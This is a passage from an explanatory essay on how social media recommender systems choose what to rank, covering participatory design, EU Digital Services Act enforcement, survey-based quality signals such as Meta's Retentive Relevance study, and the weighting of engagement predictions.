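On fairness, practitioners wanted similar items to get similar exposure and all users to get information of equal quality. Users worried that the platform might charge them more than other people or push items at them for its own profit. A platform could meet the practitioners' standard by spreading exposure evenly among restaurants and still overcharge a customer. The two groups also differed on privacy. Practitioners described removing names and other identifying details before using data. A shopkeeper had repeatedly phoned one user to make him withdraw a negative review,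 and the user feared that the man would come to find him.

The findings may not carry over to other products. All the users were between 20 and 40, seven were students, and five worked in engineering or algorithm research. Several said they didn't care how the system worked because so little was at stake. People might care more about control and transparency in a feed that supplies their news. Chen and colleagues also didn't interview restaurant owners, whose income depends on the exposure the practitioners were trying to distribute fairly.

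### Who should decide

The company usually decides whose values a recommender system serves. In *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues describe the normal process. Designers spot an opportunity, try out ideas on stored data, perhaps show an early version to a few users, and then run an A/B test, which compares how different versions perform with randomly chosen groups of users. Users mainly evaluate other people's ideas, often without knowing it. There are good reasons to leave the decision with the company. It has the data and the engineers, it can correct a mistake within hours, and courts and regulators know whom to hold responsible. It also loses money if users leave, which gives it a reason to serve them. But people who never joined can't leave, so this incentive doesn't protect them. And a company that picks survey wordings to match its own standards, as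 Cunningham described, can mistake its values for its users'.

Professional editors are better placed to decide what the public needs to know. They can recognise an important story before anyone has clicked on it, and they know which sources are reliable. Some of the young adults in Kim's study wanted trustworthy news but couldn't identify it, so deferring to an editor would have helped them find it. Some editors also answer to a public mandate, as the BBC's do under its charter. However, editors can overlook the same things as others in their profession, and readers can't vote to remove them. Their expertise also covers only part of a social feed, and gives them no special insight into whether, for example, Maria should see her cousin's wedding photographs before her neighbour's holiday photographs.

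If users each decide for themselves, nobody has to agree on a single set of values. The X study found that people with different values wanted different things from their feeds. Each person also knows more about her own life than a company does. This approach works best when the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing, and less well when they fall on others, such as a musician whose songs disappear from thousands of separately adjusted feeds. Users also choose only among the options a company has offered. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish "power to" do something within a system from "power over" the system itself. Someone who moves a slider marked "more politics" has the first kind of power, but the company still decides what counts as politics and how to judge the slider's success.

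Ekstrand and colleagues want designers to share power over the system with the people it affects. Their approach comes from participatory design, which began in the Scandinavian labour movement as a way for workers to influence workplace technology. They describe four levels of participation. At the lowest, consultation, designers informally ask people for opinions. Involvement gives people a more substantial part in decisions, and participation lets them guide the process and set its agenda. In co-production, they have an equal say over the goals and the outcome.

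For a music service, the process would start before anyone had decided to build a recommender. Listeners might say they miss new releases by artists they love. Artists might say that their old hits crowd out their recent work, and the company would need to make a profit. Listeners, artists and the company would decide together which data to use, how to select songs and what would count as success. In full co-production, listeners and artists would have as much authority as the engineers to decide whether the results justified a launch. Companies would find this the hardest part to accept, because they might have to shelve a system that had done well in an A/B test. The engineers would still explain what is technically possible and what a design was likely to do.

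The best argument for this is that people outside the company know about needs that its logs don't record. Ekstrand and colleagues also expect that people will trust a recommender more if their community helped design it, though they offer this as a hypothesis. The practical problems are considerable:

- Evaluation metrics are hard to interpret even for specialists, and some effects are invisible to any one participant. An artist can't tell from her own recommendations whether the system treats artists fairly, because that depends on what it shows everybody.
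- Participants will disagree with each other. One method is to arrange their goals in a hierarchy, but the group has to build the hierarchy itself, or the designers are back in charge.
- A workshop can't represent the population of a global platform. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest starting with small systems and specific uses.
- The company keeps the data and the computers, so its partners depend on it even when they have equal votes.

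Participation can also be token. Critics of co-design in AI have found that many projects hold a single workshop to collect comments on something the designers have already made, which some call "participation-washing". Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that most methods for co-designing recommenders don't exist yet. They argue for power-sharing on principle and from a few case studies, which don't prove that the resulting rankings would serve people better.

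These approaches suit different decisions, and a single product can use all of them. Users can reasonably choose their own topics and tone. Editors are better judges than users of whether a news story matters to the public. When a ranking affects people's income, as it does for musicians and restaurant owners, those people have a strong claim to help set the rules, because listeners and diners have little reason to consider that effect.

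### The charge of paternalism

Whoever decides, a ranking that overrides clicks can be criticised as paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for her own good. The commuter who reads celebrity stories is an adult, and she is harming nobody. If designers move those stories down because they think foreign news would be better for her, they replace her judgement with their own. They know almost nothing about her life, and their idea of a good feed probably reflects their own education and politics. Unlike a demotion that she never notices, a warning label would at least let her see the designers' opinion and ignore it.

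The usual reply is that ranking by clicks is also a choice of values. Someone decided to count clicks rather than survey answers, and to count them over a week rather than a year. Adding up clicks gives a person who clicks 200 times a day a hundred times as much influence as one who clicks twice, and gives none to people who don't use the service. Twitter counted a predicted reply for much more than a predicted like, though no user asked it to. Stray and colleagues ask what a social media recommender should optimise for, if not engagement. Any ranking has to be based on something, so designers can't avoid influencing people by declining to choose.

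The reply is right about that, but whether an override is acceptable still depends largely on the reason for it. If Maria has said in a survey that she doesn't want angry political posts, a platform that shows her fewer of them is following her own judgement, even though she sometimes clicks on them. If it demotes a post that harasses someone else, it is protecting that person, and nobody needs to claim that this is good for Maria.

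The charge is strongest when a platform overrides an adult's stated wishes for her own good. The clearest case is a person with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. The platform would be refusing an explicit request, so pointing out that relying on clicks is also a value choice doesn't answer the charge. A designer who refuses has to argue that the harm is serious and well established, or that the illness has weakened the person's ability to choose. Similar arguments are easier to make for children and much harder to make for the commuter. A team that can't make them should probably keep showing her celebrity stories.

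### What the law already requires

Articles 34 and 35 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that arise from the design and use of their services, including their recommender systems. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections, children, and physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing the recommender. Platforms therefore have to consider children and the wider public, even if their metrics don't cover these groups. The law doesn't specify how much engagement they should give up for a given reduction in harm.

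The European Commission, which enforces these rules on the largest platforms, has begun to apply them to features that keep people watching. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm that could come from endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), the Commission believes the harm comes from prolonged, compulsive use that people struggle to control. This is close to the second part of a session in Kleinberg's model, when the user has had enough and can't stop. In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that the Commission wanted Meta to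 disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion.

A further case against TikTok, announced on 6 November 2026, concerns the ranking itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reported that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere that directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators chose to study videos that were legal and broke none of TikTok's rules, such as clips about what someone eats in a day. Officials said that these could look harmless individually but do damage through repetition, particularly to young and vulnerable people. Removing individual videos wouldn't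 solve that problem, and neither would a model that scores each video without considering what the user has already seen.

The Commission used TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. It is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also makes the results hard for outsiders to check. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision. A fine could reach 6% of TikTok's annual revenue.

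Chan also reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach. The regulator thus favours what users say they want over what their behaviour suggests. X had turned towards viewing time only a month earlier. Because the Commission's remedy follows users' stated preferences, it avoids much of the charge of paternalism, but it would do less for someone who explicitly asks for videos about extreme thinness.

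Company records may matter in such disputes. Martin describes a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. An internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, showed that he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. US senators demanded answers from TikTok in August 2026.

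EU law may soon be more specific about how platforms recommend content to children. Article 28 of the DSA already requires platforms open to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on this duty include adapting recommenders to reduce children's exposure to harmful material. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children and would set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account. Because of the word "solely", a platform might try to comply by adding one lightly weighted survey prediction to an otherwise unchanged score. The proposal still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states, as Smalley (2026) explains in *European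 Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. Lisa Dittmer works for Amnesty International, which has published two major studies of TikTok's feed. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, argues that the TikTok case will bring meaningful reform only if binding rules of this general kind replace quick fixes.

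In the United States, much of the pressure has come from lawsuits by people who say that a product harmed them. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who claimed that they had damaged her health by designing their services to be addictive. Campaigners celebrated this verdict and another in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies then appealed against the verdict and its $6 million in damages (1290 WJNO, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, July 2026).

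The money is trivial for companies of this size, but a ruling that survived appeal could encourage many more claims. It would give designers less guidance than the Commission's findings do, since a damages award doesn't specify which feature to change or what to rank by. It is also difficult to separate a platform's design from its content. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have good reason to blame the design. But autoplay holds a viewer only if she wants to see the next video, so a court that penalises the feature may in practice be penalising the choice of what to play.

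## Measuring what users value

Suppose the team behind Maria's feed wants to show her posts that are informative as well as engaging. The ranking score is a weighted sum, so the team needs a number for how informative she would find each of several hundred posts, and it can't ask her about all of them.

A team that wants to promote informative posts must first decide who judges whether a post is informative. It can show users a survey question under the post or, if it wants a standard that doesn't depend on the individual user, have trained raters score the post against written guidelines. The team then has to choose a wording, a scale and a cut-off, such as counting the top two of five answers as a yes. If it surveys users, the ranking score will use the estimated chance that a user would choose one of those two answers just after seeing the post, which is a much narrower measure than the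 quality the team set out to promote.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of how platforms do this. It came out of the same workshop as the conclusion about surveys and retention that Milli and colleagues reported. At the day-long workshop, staff from seven platforms and several academics debated 20 propositions off the record. The organisers then published the propositions with the public evidence they could find for each, including company blog posts, academic papers and documents leaked from Facebook in 2021.

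Cunningham and colleagues distinguish measurements of a person from measurements of an item. Retention is a measurement of a person. A company can make it a yearly goal and a team can check it in a two-week test, but no single post has a retention rate. Surveys about general well-being or satisfaction with the whole app have the same limitation. The ranking formula therefore needs a proxy that varies from post to post.

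### Four signals besides engagement

Platforms mainly use four kinds of non-engagement signal that attach to items.

| Signal | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Item survey | A random sample of users | Very few answers |
| Quality rating | Paid raters, experts, or software trained on their ratings | Ignores differences between viewers |
| Negative feedback | Users who press a button to object | Few people press it, and some do so tactically |
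| Approval across divides | Users who usually disagree with each other | Penalises accurate items that one side dislikes |

An item survey asks users about one post or video, such as whether it was worth their time. It has an advantage over clicks and likes because it samples users at random, while a small minority of users often produces most clicks and likes. Survey answers can also clarify what a like meant. Someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. The leaked documents report that in 2020 Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

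A quality rating gives an item the same score for every user. Some ratings come from people, including editors, and others from simple calculations. Facebook has used the amount of traffic a website receives from elsewhere. Solid public evidence supported the workshop's claim that such ratings improve retention. Facebook removed many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than users with the normal ranking. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time fell by 0.5% over three weeks, then recovered within three months and overtook that of a comparison group. Ravi Iyer, a co-author who spent about four and a half years at Meta, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to convince people to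 accept a change that hurts their current metrics for a benefit two years away.

Negative feedback includes "not interested" buttons, reports to moderators, and the small X that removes a post from a Facebook feed. It is easy to collect but comes from few people. Facebook found in 2022 that users chose negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that 44% didn't know about the "Not interested" button.

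Even these sparse objections improved Facebook's feed. When the company fed them into a model that predicts dislike and used that model in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory posts became 8% to 10% less common. But some people report posts to damage a rival or advance a cause, so platforms have capped the influence of reports and considered scoring users for trustworthiness.

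Ordinary likes can also indicate quality if the platform considers who gave them. Suppose one post gets 100 likes from users on the left and 4 from users on the right, while another gets 40 from each. The first post wins on total likes, 104 to 80. If each post is instead scored by the likes from whichever side gave it fewer, the second wins, 40 to 4. Researchers call this approach bridging-based ranking, and real systems use more elaborate versions of it.

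The public evidence for bridging concerned comments and corrections more than whole feeds. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with politically mixed support tended to be much better than those that pleased only one side. Twitter's Community Notes, in which users write corrections to tweets, favours notes that appeal to both sides of a dispute, and the company's researchers found these notes more helpful. Jonathan Stray, another co-author, told Hendrix that an article both parties like is probably better "in some societal sense" than one only one party likes. But an accurate report on a politician's misconduct may please only one party, so a team that cares about accuracy can't rely on this signal alone.

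### Predicting answers that nobody gave

Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which the Chinese company Kuaishou asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The survey appears on about 0.5% of views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the surveys they see, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer per 10,000 views.

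Platforms therefore survey a few users and predict how everyone else would answer. They turn each answer into a label, such as 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied, and train a model to predict the label from information about the user, the item and the user's behaviour towards similar items. The model can estimate how Maria would answer about any post, including one she hasn't seen, and the platform includes this estimate in the ranking score alongside its prediction of whether she'll click "like". Stray told Hendrix that guessing a person's survey answer sounds ridiculous but isn't really different from guessing whether that person will click.

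YouTube was an early large-scale user of the method. After it moved from clicks to watch time, some viewers still stayed up late watching random videos and regretted it, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). YouTube began asking people to rate videos from one to five stars and to give a reason for a high or low rating. It counted only videos with four or five stars towards "valued watchtime". Engineers trained a model on the answers to predict ratings for everybody, and kept some answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

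For news and information, YouTube gave the judgements of trained raters priority over viewer satisfaction, because a viewer may be satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Critics doubted that the satisfaction surveys had changed much. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, argued that the evidence suggested the system still put engagement ahead of people's well-being.

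Newer systems predict several survey answers at once. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a TikTok model that estimates how likely a user is to give each answer, such as that they dislike a video or find it sexually suggestive. Each estimate has its own weight in the ranking score.

Engineers also have to keep billions of clicks from outweighing the few survey answers. Li and colleagues give the answers their own small set of parameters inside the main model, and behavioural data can't overwrite those parameters. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a simpler solution for the company's short-video feed. A small separate model takes the main model's predictions, such as the chance of a like, and learns which combinations go with a good survey answer.

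These predictions are rough. One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. Meta reports better results for a yes-or-no version of its question about whether a video matches the user's interests. Accuracy rose from 59.5% with an older rule to 71.5% with a new model, and 63% of the videos that the new model classified as matches were correct. Weak predictions can still improve a feed on average over millions of rankings, but they aren't a reliable guide to what a particular user thinks of a particular post.

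Predicting survey answers from behaviour also loses some of the information the survey was meant to collect. If two users have identical histories but one of them regrets the hours she spent, a model that uses only their histories will give both the same estimate. More survey answers of the same kind won't fix this, because the model still has no information that distinguishes the two users.

### A question about coming back

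*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, is the most detailed published study of a survey signal, from the wording of the question to its effect on a live feed. It compares three survey questions on a large, unnamed social media platform.

| Measure | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely the user is to come back to the platform for "more posts like this" | 63,708 |
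| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

Each question had five possible answers. The surveys ran separately in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They appeared at random straight after a video, whether the person had watched or skipped it. Before the launch, the researchers tested the new question on eight Americans, who thought aloud as they answered. Seven could reliably tell it apart from the other two questions.

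People who answer surveys differ from people who don't, so Bakhshi and colleagues weighted each answer in inverse proportion to the person's chance of answering. Suppose 10,000 regular users would rate a video 5, and 3% of them answer. Another 10,000 occasional users would rate it 3, and 1% of them answer. The company gets 300 fives and 100 threes, an average of 4.5, although the true average is 4. With weighting, the 300 fives count as 300 ÷ 0.03 = 10,000 people and the 100 threes as 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000, so the average is 4.

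Each person's chance of answering is unknown, so the researchers estimated it from age, region, time on the platform and levels of activity. They chose the estimates so that the weighted respondents would resemble the wider population on those characteristics, and the remaining differences were all below a tenth of a standard deviation. They also trimmed extreme weights so that a few rare respondents wouldn't dominate the average. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, so if unhappy users ignore surveys more often than contented users with the same measured characteristics, the weighted average will still be too high.

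The researchers then tested whether a person's answer about one video helped predict their return the next day. Someone counted as returning only if they watched more than a minimal number of videos. The baseline model already used 28 days of the person's history, their activity that day, their reaction to the video, the video's subject and information about who they were. The next table shows the results of adding the answer to each question. The second measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to one who didn't. Low-signal users are those with little history on the platform.

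| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With Interest Matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Among low-signal users, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. AUC rose more for this group than for all users, but accuracy rose less (three points versus five), although Bakhshi and colleagues describe the gains as more pronounced for low-signal users.

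To use the answers in the ranking, the team trained a model to predict them for every user and video. It counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative, and dropped neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. If p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, the final score is:

- base score + α, if p is above 0.76
- base score − β × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38
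- the base score unchanged, if p is anywhere in between

The team could adjust α and β. It chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would get a positive answer, and the lower one so that 60% of the videos below it would get a negative answer. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.5, a video with a base score of 0.40 rises to 0.45 when p is 0.80, stays at 0.40 when p is 0.60, and drops to 0.30 when p is 0.18. Every video that qualifies gets the same boost, but the demotion grows as p falls. Scaling the demotion makes some sense because about four in ten demotions are mistakes, and a video just under the threshold loses almost nothing.

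A 14-day A/B test compared the new ranking with the old one. The table gives the changes with 95% confidence intervals.

| Metric | Change (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | +0.004 to +0.056 |
| Comments, messages and similar activity | +0.052 | +0.013 to +0.091 |
| Likes | +0.169 | +0.069 to +0.269 |
| Skips | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Content that users reported | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
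| Reports relative to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| Presses of "not interested" | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |

The paper labels these figures as percentage changes in one place and percentage points in another. Percentage change is the more natural reading, because sessions per user isn't a percentage. If so, the new ranking produced about three extra sessions for every 10,000, with an interval from less than one to nearly six. The drop in complaints is larger and much more certain.

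The effect on retention and the five-point gain in accuracy measure different things, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. The accuracy test used what people had actually said, while the ranking used an estimate of what they would say, based partly on the platform's existing behavioural predictions.

### What the evidence on retention now looks like

In 2024, the claim that survey answers help retention rested on platforms' private experience. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they knew of no clear public evidence for it, though their abstract states the claim without that caveat. Several platforms had reported at the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and that others didn't. Companies have since published their own results.

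| Source | Question | Reported effect on return |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (TikTok) | Liking, and suitability for the platform | +0.01% in a long-term test |
| Li and colleagues (Kuaishou) | Satisfaction with the video | +0.042% and +0.043% in two 7-day tests |
| Bakhshi and colleagues (Meta) | Likelihood of returning | +0.030% in a 14-day test |
| Meta (Facebook Reels) | Match with interests | An improvement, with no figure |

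The results all agree, so public evidence now supports the workshop's claim. However, the effects are tiny, and companies have little reason to publish failed tests. TikTok's figure measures an improvement to an existing survey model, so it doesn't show how much the platform gained by adopting surveys. Still, none of the four lost visits by using its survey, and all four reported fewer complaints or fewer dissatisfied answers. In a test on more than 10 million users, Meta found 5.4% more high ratings and 6.84% fewer low ones.

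### Return and worth

Of Meta's three questions, "Worth Your Time" comes closest to measuring what a user values on reflection, but it did not improve predictions of whether users would return. A company that wants retention would reasonably prefer the question about returning. Unsurprisingly, that question did best, since it almost asks users to forecast the outcome the company is trying to predict. Someone who spends every evening on videos she considers a waste of time, and knows she will do the same tomorrow, can truthfully answer "very likely" to the question about returning and "not at all" to "Worth Your Time". As *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes, people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative.

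The two measures often agree, with a correlation of 0.63 across users and subjects. The correlation was higher for videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself projects (0.69) and lower for those about celebrities, technology and fashion (0.51). A ranking based on intention to return is therefore most likely to differ from users' judgement of worth on subjects like celebrity news.

The A/B test can't show whether that happened, because the published results cover visits, activity and complaints but not users' answers to "Was this video worth your time?" Fewer complaints benefit users, but a video can waste their time without anyone reporting it.

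Failure to predict whether users return is also a poor reason to drop a survey question. Answers to the Interest Matching question didn't predict return either, yet Meta uses the identical question on Facebook Reels and says that ranking by it improved retention. One video is a small part of a day's viewing, so a user's opinion of it may hardly affect whether they come back the next day, but ranking by such opinions changes every video they see. Ranking by "Worth Your Time" might also improve retention, but the only question Bakhshi and colleagues used in the ranking was the one about returning.

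A team that cares about both whether users return and whether they value what they watch can measure the two separately. It can rank videos using the question that predicts return and keep asking a random sample of users whether their videos were worth their time. If users return more often but rate their videos as less worthwhile, the ranking is helping the platform while making users worse off.

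### How the measurements fail

Survey questions can be worded in ways that fail to separate good items from adequate ones. Participants in the workshop said it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar, which may also help explain why that question did poorly in Meta's test. The problem is easy to spot because answers cluster at the top of the scale. YouTube once addressed it by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

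A small change in wording can also change what the question measures. Platforms have found large differences between users' answers when asked whether a post makes them angry and when asked whether it would make people angry. A team can check for this by randomly assigning two wordings to viewers of the same posts. If the answers rank the posts differently, the two questions are measuring different things, and the team has to decide which one it meant to measure.

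Differences in who answers a survey can distort the results even when the question is good. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), studied a Google recommender on which users answered about 2% of surveys. Response rates rose with satisfaction scores, so the raw average overstated satisfaction. When the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this and used the resulting satisfaction predictions in the ranking, unsatisfying experiences fell most among people who rarely answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most, whose opinions had previously counted for too much.

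A team can check for this problem by comparing predicted and actual answers separately for likely and unlikely respondents. At TikTok, in the quarter of cases where a response was least likely, the unweighted model predicted complaints about sexual content 74% less often than people made them. Weighting reduced the shortfall to 46%, which is still a large error. Yu and colleagues report that weighting also increased the apparent benefit of a launch, from a 1.44% drop in these complaints to a 3.9% drop.

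The rule for when to show a survey can exclude some users. Kuaishou asks its question only after seven seconds or half the video, so that people judge something they have watched, but this leaves out anyone who swipes away in disgust after two seconds. Some respondents may also tap at random to clear the screen, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge is an unsolved problem.

A short test can get the direction of an effect wrong. Facebook's users were more active a month after the company removed its quality terms but less active two years later, a reversal that is visible only if the experiment keeps running. Kuaishou's test lasted one week and Meta's lasted two. An earlier version of Meta's study, *Retentive Relevance* (2025), linked the results to long-term value and sustained retention. The published version limits its claims to the next day and the 14-day test, and acknowledges that these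 results don't establish any longer-run value to users. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), from the team behind a news service built for experiments, reports that little or no published research has followed users' experience of a recommender over time.

Asking users about one video also can't detect harm that builds up over many, since they might rate each dieting video in a "rabbit hole" highly. Surveys about the whole experience could in principle detect this harm, but they rarely pick up the effect of a ranking change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such changes typically move measures of well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and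 a group that had gone six months without it.

Survey questions about specific experiences work better than broad questions about well-being. Ranking changes often affect how many people say they have recently seen nudity or experienced bullying, and one platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but had great difficulty improving teenagers' general well-being. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, since a 1% change in the average may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Engineers working on YouTube's recommender therefore measured how much "unhealthy" material reached the 5% of users most exposed to it, and adjusted the system to reduce that figure instead of the average.

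## Combining the measurements in one ranking score

Once a platform has trained a model on survey answers, it can predict both what Maria would do with each post and how she would answer a survey question about it. She still sees a single list, so the platform has to combine these predictions into one score per post. Most large platforms use a weighted sum like X's. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even when every prediction stays the same.

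### The weighted sum

With k predictions for a post, the ranking score is:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is a prediction about one user and one post. It is usually the probability that the user will take a particular action, such as commenting, but it can also be an amount. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a leaked TikTok formula that includes expected playing time alongside the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play. Each w is the weight the company gives to the corresponding prediction, and unwelcome actions such as reports get negative weights. A model learns to make the predictions from data, but employees usually choose the weights using A/B tests, surveys and their own judgement.

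Suppose Maria's feed has room for one of two posts. Post A is an argument and post B is a tutorial. The last column of the table gives the predicted chance that she would give a favourable answer to a survey question about each post.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Favourable survey answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (argument) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Post B (tutorial) | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

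The company first ignores the survey and gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 5:

A = (1 × 0.04) + (15 × 0.03) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.54

B = (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.005) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.225

The argument (A) ranks well above the tutorial (B), and comments supply 0.45 of its 0.54 points. If the company cuts the comment weight to 1, A's score drops to 0.12 and B's to 0.155, so the tutorial ranks first. The order changes at a comment weight of 2.4.

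The company could instead keep the comment weight at 15 and add the survey prediction with a weight of s. A then scores 0.54 + 0.3s and B scores 0.225 + 0.6s, so B ranks higher once s exceeds 1.05. A smaller weight narrows the gap without changing the order. For example, s = 0.1 reduces A's lead only from 0.315 to 0.285. The company could then truthfully say that it ranks by what users tell it while still showing Maria the same post as before.

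Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all of them doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. But a signal with a larger weight doesn't always contribute more to the score. At the point where B catches up, the survey weight is 1.05 and the comment weight is 15, yet the survey contributes 0.63 to B's score and comments contribute 0.075. People comment on few of the posts they see, so the predicted probability of a comment is small and needs a large weight to have much effect.

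### Three tests for a weight

Smitha Milli, who also led the 2023 Twitter audit, and her co-authors asked what the weights ought to be. Their model has one user and two producers, each offering one item. One of the items is worth more to the user on reflection. The platform can't observe this worth, so it ranks the two items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, and the user benefits when the better item comes first. Milli, Pierson and Garg judge each behaviour by three properties:

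- *Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely the behaviour is on the better item than on the worse one. People click on good and bad videos alike but mostly like the good ones, so a like is more value-faithful than a click.
- *Strategy-robustness* is how much it costs a producer to provoke the behaviour without improving the item. A misleading headline costs almost nothing, so clicks do badly on this test.
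- *Noisiness* is how much the predictions would vary if the platform had trained its model on a different sample of data. Netflix came to rely more on viewing than on ratings because it had so much more viewing data.

If producers don't react to the weights, the best weights for the user follow a simple rule:

weight of a behaviour ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance of its predictions

If a survey answer is three times as value-faithful as a like, but its predictions have twelve times the variance, it should get a quarter of the weight of a like. So the most value-faithful behaviour shouldn't always get the most weight. This matters a lot for a company like Kuaishou, which gets less than one survey answer per 10,000 views. Collecting more answers would reduce the variance and justify a higher weight.

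In the full model, producers do react, and each can put effort into provoking any of the behaviours. The best amount of effort for each behaviour is proportional to its weight divided by the difficulty of manipulating it. If comments and likes were equally easy to provoke, weights of 15 and 1 would lead producers to put fifteen times as much effort into comments as into likes.

Both producers end up making the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the better item comes first exactly as often as it would if neither made any. The best weights for the user therefore don't depend on how easy a behaviour is to game. But the producers waste effort keeping up with each other, so they are better off with weights that favour behaviours that are hard to fake and closely reflect value. More noise in the predictions doesn't consistently help or hurt producers. Effort gains them little when predictions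 are very noisy, because the ranking is mostly luck, or when predictions are very precise, because the better item is nearly certain to win.

Gaming may still harm users, because the efforts cancel only if both producers face the same costs. Cunningham pointed out that a publisher willing to print false headlines has more headlines to choose from than an honest one. Such a publisher can probably attract clicks at lower cost, and the worse item would then gain. The model also assumes that each item's worth is fixed, and Milli, Pierson and Garg note that the result would not hold if effort made items better.

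They then tried the rule on a dataset of about 70 million links shared publicly on Facebook. Users could respond to a link with a like or one of five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry). The researchers assumed that a "love" showed full value, and set the value-faithfulness of each other reaction equal to its correlation with "love". For each month of 2017, they calculated weights and used them to rank the following month's links, keeping only links with at least 100,000 views. They compared their weights with ones that considered value-faithfulness but ignored noise, and with the weights Facebook reportedly used.

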